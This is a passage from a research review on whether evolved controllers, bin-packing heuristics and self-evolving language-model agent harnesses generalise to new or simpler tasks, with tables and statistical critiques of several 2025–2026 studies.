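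The drop in performance on the original body is harder to interpret. Each run had at most 5,000 generations and each generation used one body, so with 64 bodies in rotation, each came up at most about 78 times. The controllers may have done worse because they had less practice with the original body, as Triebold and Yaman acknowledge, rather than because no single network can control all the bodies well. Much longer runs would show how much of the drop remains when practice is equal.

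The order of training also mattered. In CartPole and Bipedal Walker, controllers generalised best when the body changed in small, regular steps. They did worse when each new body was random, and worst when the body changed in large random steps through the range. Jakobi used random changes to stop controllers from relying on false details, whereas Triebold and Yaman wanted controllers to cope with real differences, which may be easier to learn when the change is gradual.

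### The River Crossing tasks

Researchers also use simple environments to find out why agents succeed or fail in richer ones. *Explaining Evolutionary Agent-Based Models via Principled Simplification*, by Barnes, Ghouri and Lewis, examined how well this works. They evolved one set of agents in a full task and another in a miniature version, then checked whether the same changes had the same effects in both. No agent moved between environments, so the study tested whether the researchers' conclusions transferred.

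In the full River Crossing Task, an agent moves on a 19-by-19 grid divided by a river. It has to reach an object on the far side, but it drowns if it steps into the water. To cross, it must pick up a stone and drop it in the river as a bridge. Building the bridge does not itself raise an agent's score, so selection can do little to favour bridge-building until an agent both builds a bridge and crosses it. The researchers who introduced the task addressed this by also scoring agents on easier maps, including one with the bridge already in place.

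The miniature version is a row of five cells, with water at the left end, a stone at the right end and the agent in the middle. The agent's genome is two numbers, (R, L), for how many steps it takes to the right and then to the left. Only 12 combinations are possible without leaving the row, and the best is (2, 4), which fetches the stone and carries it to the water. Fitness is

f = 10s − 10w − c × m

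where s is 1 if the agent builds the bridge, w is 1 if it drowns, m is the number of steps, and c is 1 if movement has a cost and 0 if it does not.

If movement has no penalty, an agent that wanders without drowning scores 0, the same as one that stays put, so mutations can accumulate until one of them completes the bridge. If each step subtracts a point, staying put still scores 0, while (2, 3) scores −5 and (2, 4) scores 4. An agent one step short of success then scores lower than one that never moves, so selection pushes the population away from the solution. Barnes and colleagues predicted that a movement penalty would have the same effect in the full task, where the agents were neural networks.

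| Population | Cost of movement | Runs that solved the miniature | Runs that solved the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | No | 92% | 31% |
| 1 agent | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| 5 agents | No | 73% | 26% |
| 5 agents | Yes | 14% | 8% |

The prediction was right. Movement costs changed the success rate in the full task by 21 and 18 percentage points, and with 100 runs in each condition, differences that size are too large to be chance. Barnes and colleagues also say that the effect of a larger population carried over, since success without movement costs fell in both versions. This evidence is much weaker, because a fall from 31% to 26% could easily be chance. They also changed the rule for replacing agents when they enlarged the population, and they suspect that the rule, rather than the number of agents, caused the fall in the miniature.

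Results in the miniature also failed to predict how adding random agents would affect the full task. Barnes and colleagues sometimes replaced the worst agent in a population of five with a random newcomer instead of a mutated copy of the best. In the miniature with movement costs, doing this 10% of the time raised the success rate from 14% to 64%. In the full task, the rate stayed at 8%, and it was no higher even when every replacement was a newcomer.

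The size of the miniature explains the difference. A random newcomer has a 1 in 12 chance of being the best possible agent. If one arrives in 10% of generations, the chance that at least one of them is the best agent within 100 generations is

1 − (1 − 0.1/12)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57

Adding the 14% of runs that succeed without newcomers gives about 63%, almost exactly the observed rate. In the full task, a newcomer is a neural network with random weights and is very unlikely to solve the problem by luck.

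Barnes and colleagues conclude that a simplified version can predict effects that depend on a problem's structure, if it keeps that structure, but may fail to predict effects that depend on scale. The penalty for moving made near-successes worse than doing nothing in both versions, while random newcomers helped because there were only 12 possibilities.

It isn't always obvious which structure a simplification has kept. In the full task, an agent stayed still when its network gave it no goal. The original task description did not specify this, and Barnes and colleagues could reasonably have made such agents wander at random. Every agent would then have moved at every step, so no agent could have saved points by staying still. The trap would have disappeared from the full task, and the miniature's prediction about the movement penalty would have been wrong.

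## Packing heuristics and language-model agents evolved against benchmarks

Researchers who evolve software against a benchmark usually test it on tasks that differ from the training tasks but are no simpler. These tests therefore provide evidence about overfitting in general, but only a few directly examine moves to simpler environments. People can often read evolved software and work out what its success depends on, which is harder to do with an evolved neural network.

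In this kind of evolution, a language model produces the mutations. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2023, starts from a program in which only one function can change. The system repeatedly shows a language model some of the highest-scoring versions of that function so far, asks for a new one, and scores it on training problems. A related system, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), evolves a short description of each idea along with the code. Neither system changes the language model itself.

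### Packing items into bins

A common test for these systems is online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each one into a bin before the next arrives. All the bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. Two classical rules are First-Fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and Best-Fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch and EoH evolve a function that scores each bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

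Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five evolved rules with five classical ones. FunSearch produced three of the evolved rules. Two of these, FS1 and FS2, were trained on items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and the third, FSW, was trained on sizes from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems. The Evolution of Heuristics system produced the other two, EoH and EoC, which were also trained on Weibull sizes.

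Sim and colleagues measured each rule's excess, the percentage by which its bin count exceeded a lower bound (total item size divided by bin capacity). On Weibull problems like those FSW had trained on, with 5,000 items each, FSW's excess was 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for Best-Fit. FS1 also beat Best-Fit on all four sets of problems with evenly spread item sizes. The rules had therefore not merely overfitted to their training instances.

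The main comparison used 6,064 problems from 12 datasets, with a wide range of item sizes and capacities. Best-Fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85% over the lower bound on the number of bins, and other rules beat it on only two datasets. FSW had an average excess of 113.21%, which means it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. It was the worst rule on every dataset, even one where item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, as in its training, but with different parameters. Among the other evolved rules, FS1 came second overall, EoC was the best on the Weibull dataset, and FS2 was the best on one dataset but did poorly on average.

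Excess is not a normalised score, because the lower bound may be unreachable. If 100 items of size 60 arrive and each bin holds 100, the lower bound is 60 bins, but any rule needs 100. A high excess can therefore result from the difficulty of the problems alone. Difficulty can't explain FSW's failure, though, since Best-Fit packed the same items.

Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numbers in the evolved rules with a standard tuning program, which changed the average excess across all datasets by at most 2.5%. They suggest that no amount of tuning could fix rules this specialised. But they tuned each rule on problems like those it had evolved on. Tuning it on each new dataset would show whether the rule's form was at fault or only its numbers.

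### What the evolved rules depend on

FS1 is simple enough for people to work out why it succeeds. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, show that if an item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, FS1 uses a bin where the fit is tight. Otherwise it uses the first bin where the item would leave a gap of more than 21, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21.

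Suppose a bin of capacity 150 has 50 units free and an item of size 35 arrives. Best-Fit might put it there, leaving 15 units. No item in the training problems is smaller than 20, so those 15 units would stay empty. FS1 puts the item elsewhere and keeps the 50 units free. About one item in ten has a size from 43 to 50 and would fill or nearly fill that space.

This works only if enough items are still to come. Herrmann and Pallez found that FS1 used about 2% fewer bins than Best-Fit on lists of 500 items, but more on average on lists of fewer than 90. FS1 had evolved on lists of 120, so the shorter lists were a smaller version of the same task, and there it lost its advantage. It can't adapt to the list's length because its function receives only the size of the item and the space in each bin.

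FS1 also depends on the minimum item size. If items could be as small as 5, a gap of 15 would still be useful, so there would be less reason to avoid it. For someone who wants a general bin-packing rule, this dependence is overfitting to a setting. Herrmann and Pallez replaced the two limits, 7 and 21, with adjustable numbers. They report that the resulting rule is simpler than the evolved ones, packs better and works on a much broader set of problems.

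FSW is harder to understand. Its last step subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, and Herrmann and Pallez needed several sets of experiments to find out what this does. Without that step, the rule would use an open bin only if the item fitted exactly, and would otherwise open a new one. Exact fits are rare when capacities run into the thousands, which may partly explain why FSW wasted so many bins.

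### Problems that each rule wins

Sim and colleagues then evolved problems to suit each rule instead. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged a list of items until the chosen rule needed fewer bins than any of the other nine. They found 100 such problems for every rule except Next-Fit, which keeps only one bin open at a time. Even Worst-Fit, which puts each item into the emptiest bin, was the best rule on 100 problems. Someone who chooses the test problems can therefore make almost any of these rules look the best.

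The 900 evolved problems also changed the ranking of the rules. The table shows how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on problems it did not win.

| Rule | Evolved problems | The 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS2 | 28% | 27% |
| FS1 | 20% | 30% |
| Best-Fit | 12% | 40% |

This is probably because all the evolved problems used item sizes between 20 and 100, the range on which FS1 and FS2 were trained, and only the order of the items was unusual. The two rules therefore handled new orders but did worse than Best-Fit when the sizes changed.

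*RAISE* (2026) tries to prevent this by searching for difficult problems while the rules evolve. In its tests on unfamiliar distributions, EoH wasted 5.182% of the space when item sizes followed a uniform distribution, while Best-Fit wasted 1.717%. The rules that evolved against difficult problems beat Best-Fit on lists of 5,000 items or more, although Best-Fit remained strong on lists of 1,000. The method needed only five ordinary training problems, which suggests that the variety of training problems matters more than their number. Jakobi's noisy simulations also relied on variety during training.

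### Evolving the harness of an agent

The same loop can evolve an agent's harness, or scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. In each round, the agent attempted the training tasks, and a second agent rewrote the harness using a summary of the first agent's successes and failures.

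Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies often evolved a harness and reported its score on the same tasks. They split the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing the best version, and 34 test tasks. The average success rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. The rate rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini.

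They attribute this to severe overfitting to the training tasks, but their other results suggest that evolution may have found few useful changes, whether general or specific to those tasks. When they evolved and scored the harness on all 89 tasks, success on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose.

The test was also too small to rule out a modest improvement. Each score came from two runs on 34 tasks, or 68 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 8 points, or 5 points when averaged over three models. The true standard error is probably smaller, because some tasks are so easy or so hard that the result never changes, but a real gain of a few points could still have gone unnoticed.

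Wang and colleagues also compared harness evolution with a simpler method that used the same number of attempts. It tried each task five times and kept any answer that passed the benchmark's tests. This solved 82.0% of the tasks, so some of the gains in earlier studies may have come from repeated attempts. But this method needs five attempts and a reliable test for every new task, whereas a better harness would improve even the first attempt.

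### Adapting to one game at a time

Harness evolution did much better in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover the rules and goals of an unfamiliar visual game, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. Wang and colleagues let agents edit their own memory, skills and tools while playing. Over 25 games, these agents averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for an agent that could retry but not change its harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1.

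Editing memory alone brought the scores to 59.3 and 25.9, so the new skills and tools accounted for much of the improvement. Some of the tools compared successive images or tracked routes. Scores rose less on the game tasks of another benchmark, EdgeBench, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

In these experiments, the harness adapted to the game on which it was scored. Close adaptation is appropriate if the purpose is to play that game. The results therefore do not contradict the flat score on Terminal-Bench, where the harness was tested on unseen tasks. Testing a harness on a different game from the one it adapted to would show whether tools such as image comparison are useful more generally.

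### DarwinX

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, report more success on new tasks. Their system keeps an archive of harnesses, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but adds a limit on how much a new version may lose. If Δₜ is the change in the success rate on task t from parent to child, the child survives when

Σ Δₜ > 0 and Σ max(−Δₜ, 0) ≤ δ

The first condition requires a net gain, and the second limits the total loss on tasks where the child does worse. DarwinX also tries to merge versions that solve different tasks.

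On TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, the harness was evolved on 94 training tasks and tested on 41 new ones. The agent solved 28 of the new tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, up from 25 with the original harness, and 23 with GPT-5.5, up from 20.

These gains are too small to establish much. For the Opus pair, Zhang, Dai and colleagues report a p-value of 0.45 on McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two versions had different results. That value is consistent with the evolved harness solving five tasks that the original failed and failing two that the original solved. The GPT-5.5 result is weaker still, because three of the original harness's failures were due to faults in the computing infrastructure. Without them, it might have solved as many as 23 tasks.

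During evolution, the score on a changing subset of the training tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, compared with a gain of 7 points on the new tasks. Most of the improvement on the training tasks was therefore specific to them or due to lucky scores during selection. Four specialised versions solved between 24 and 27 of the new tasks, and the merged version solved 28. Zhang, Dai and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping a varied archive, but differences of one to four tasks could easily be due to chance.

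A far larger gain came from tasks in web browsers. The harness evolved on 300 artificial tasks graded by a language model. It was then tested on 1,260 real tasks with exact checks. Success rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any answer reached by forbidden means as a failure. Chance can't explain the difference. But the artificial tasks came from descriptions of the same ten web applications as the real ones, so the test changed the tasks and the grading but not the applications.

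The original harness was also a poor starting point, since its designers had built it for programming. An existing browser harness with the same language model scored 86.1%, so about 43 of the 50 points only brought the agent up to the level of software people had already written.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine on two benchmarks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues took agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on one of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and tested them on the other. SWE-bench contains problems from real Python projects, which may require changes to several files. Polyglot's tasks span several programming languages and mostly require writing a solution in one file.

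| | Tested on SWE-bench | Tested on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot | 24.5% | 30.7% |

Both agents beat the starting agent on the benchmark they had never seen, so some of what evolved was useful on both. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect general skill rather than overfitting. The evidence is more mixed when the agents are compared with the native agents in the table. On Polyglot, the agent from SWE-bench scored only 1.8 points below the native agent. On SWE-bench, the agent from Polyglot scored 25.5 points below the native agent, because it improved on the starting agent by only 4.5 points and the native agent improved by 30.

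The agent from SWE-bench may simply be better in general, which would raise the second figure and lower the first. The full contrast cancels that effect:

½ × (50.0 + 30.7 − 28.9 − 24.5) ≈ 13.7 points

Part of each agent's success therefore seems to depend on the benchmark it evolved on. The language model may also matter, because the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve tasks during evolution on SWE-bench and o3-mini during evolution on Polyglot. The table has only one evolved agent per benchmark, so chance differences between runs could matter too.

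Polyglot tasks are simpler in that they involve fewer files, and transfer to Polyglot went better than transfer from it. An agent that can find its way around a large project may need few new skills to work on one file, while the reverse is less likely. However, the starting agent scored lower on Polyglot, so the benchmark is not easier overall.

### Why the results differ

A harness that starts from a low score has more failures to fix and fewer successes to spoil. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express this as

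Δ = (1 − p₀) × r − p₀ × q

where p₀ is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the new harness fixes, and q is the share of successes that it spoils. The new harness is better overall only if

q < r × (1 − p₀) / p₀

Xia and colleagues used four methods to evolve harnesses on tasks from one benchmark, then tested the harnesses on DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 programming tasks. All four methods used the same language model, starting harness and records of earlier attempts. The starting harness solved 73.2% of the DeepSWE tasks. Meta-Harness, one of the four methods, had raised the score on its training tasks but reduced success on DeepSWE to 69.0%, much like overdesign in robot swarms. Two other methods reached 73.5%, and the researchers' own method reached 76.4%.

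The Meta-Harness version gained 12.7 points from new successes and lost 16.8 from new failures. That corresponds to r = 0.47 and q = 0.23. If the starting agent had solved only 20% of the tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did on SWE-bench, the same rates would have given

0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.23 ≈ 0.33

or a gain of 33 points. The real rates would differ from one benchmark to another, but the example shows how the same kind of harness can look excellent with a weak starting agent and harmful with a strong one. It also fits the large gain in the browser tasks, where the original harness solved fewer than half. The starting level can't explain everything, though. Wang and colleagues' agents and the TerminalWorld agents started from similar scores.

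Those two experiments used different methods. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds and made one attempt per task with each harness. DarwinX repeated its measurements, limited losses and could learn from another agent's successful attempts. The number of training tasks may also matter. Xia and colleagues' harness did worse than the original on DeepSWE when evolved on 25 or 50 tasks, and better when evolved on 75 or 100. The two experiments fall on either side of that change, with 45 training tasks in one and 94 in the other, although the tasks and methods were different.

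There is less evidence that the language model is responsible. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved a harness with GPT-5.4 and then used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where success rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used for evolution and from 70.2% to 73.6% on new tasks. The harness therefore also helped a model it was not evolved with, but more than half of the gain on the evolution tasks did not carry over to new ones. DarwinX used newer models than Wang and colleagues did, and these may write better changes, but no experiment ran both methods with the same models.

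The samples are too small to show whether the two results disagree. The 7-point gain has a standard error of about 6, so the true gain could be zero, and the flat score has an error of up to 5, so a modest gain is possible there too. If the Opus results are typical, an experiment would need about 250 new tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gain. Researchers could run both methods from the same starting harness and test them on that many new tasks.

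A broader mix of training tasks may also reduce overfitting. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) notes that gains in earlier work often shrank or vanished on new tasks. It draws every batch of training tasks from five benchmarks and also tests the harness on five others. A change that helps on only one benchmark is then less likely to survive, just as a packing rule that suits only one range of sizes scores worse on varied problems.

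### Repairing failures without improving elsewhere

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents learn from failure alone. The researchers chose tasks that an agent had failed three times in a row and let it attempt them one after another. After each failure, the agent could change its stored lessons, its skills or its harness, but it never saw the official result. They tested three such systems in four environments, covering household tasks in a text game, customer service, online shopping and website navigation.

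The agents sometimes solved a failed task when they retried it with the new lesson, but they rarely improved on new tasks. On a copy of Reddit, for example, one agent solved 11.1% of the failed tasks on a retry, while its success on 27 new tasks fell from 55.56% to 48.15%. That is a drop of only two tasks, but the pattern recurred across models and environments. A few agents improved, including one in the shopping environment whose average score rose from 21.64 to 32.18.

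Some of the repairs may be luck. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, and it still has a 10% chance of solving it on the next attempt. On the website tasks, agents solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of failed tasks on a retry, so luck, rather than the lessons, could account for a good part of that success.

Many of the lessons were wrong. Human reviewers found that one agent in the household game had blamed the wrong cause in 46.5% of its updates. Other lessons were too broad. One agent, which had needed to go back before starting a new search, made a rule of always going back from a page of results. Zhao and colleagues then removed every lesson that people could not confirm. The agents became slightly better at repairing old failures, but in four of five cases they still did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. Even the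 correct lessons were often tied to the steps of one task.

Learning from successful attempts improved performance on new tasks much more than learning from failures, even when the agents that learned from failures saw the official results. A successful attempt shows a whole sequence of actions that works. This might give DarwinX an advantage, since it can draw on other agents' successes. But the training tasks also differed in difficulty, because the successful attempts came from tasks the agent had solved three times in a row and the failures came from tasks it had never solved.

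In the experiment with failures, the training tasks were all beyond the agent at the start, while the new tasks included many it could already do, so the experiment was partly a move from hard tasks to easier ones. A lesson such as giving up after three unsuccessful explanations can make the agent fail a task it would otherwise have finished. Researchers could separate the effect of difficulty from that of failure by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same tasks.

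### From hard tasks to easy ones

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* includes a more direct test of this kind, with agents trained by reinforcement learning. It divided the tasks in each of five environments into easy and hard by how often a language model solved them before training. Some agents trained only on hard tasks and others only on easy ones, so the agents trained on easy tasks can serve as native agents when both groups face easy tasks. The table gives both groups' scores on the easy tasks for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

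| Environment | Smaller model, trained on easy | Smaller model, trained on hard | Larger model, trained on easy | Larger model, trained on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 90.3 | 86.1 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| SearchQA (answering questions) | 82.7 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 97.6 | 95.0 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 93.2 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
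| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 93.4 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 92.8 |

With the smaller model, agents trained on hard tasks scored an average of 3.0 points lower on easy tasks than agents trained on easy ones. With the larger model, they scored an average of 1.7 points higher. The largest differences were both in SearchQA, in opposite directions. This may be because the smaller model solved few of the hard questions and so had few correct answers to learn from. Before training, it answered 6.5% of them correctly, compared with 10.4% for the larger model.

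Moving agents to another environment reduced their gains far more. Agents trained in one environment improved there by an average of 51 points with the smaller model and 41 with the larger one, but by only about 3 points on average in the other four environments. Gains carried over better between some pairs of environments. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's score in WebShop from 28.59 to 47.07, apparently because the agent had learned to write better search queries. An agent trained in WebShop itself scored 86.50.

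The easy and hard tasks within an environment shared the same actions, kinds of observation and feedback. Moving agents from hard to easy tasks therefore removed nothing they might have relied on, which may be why the move hurt their performance so little. For instance, the BabyAI agent that came to depend on a list of available actions still had that list in the easy tasks. Researchers could test evolved harnesses more strictly by removing one feature at a time from a programming benchmark, such as a project's existing tests or the notes that explain its code. A harness evolved without that feature would serve as the native agent.
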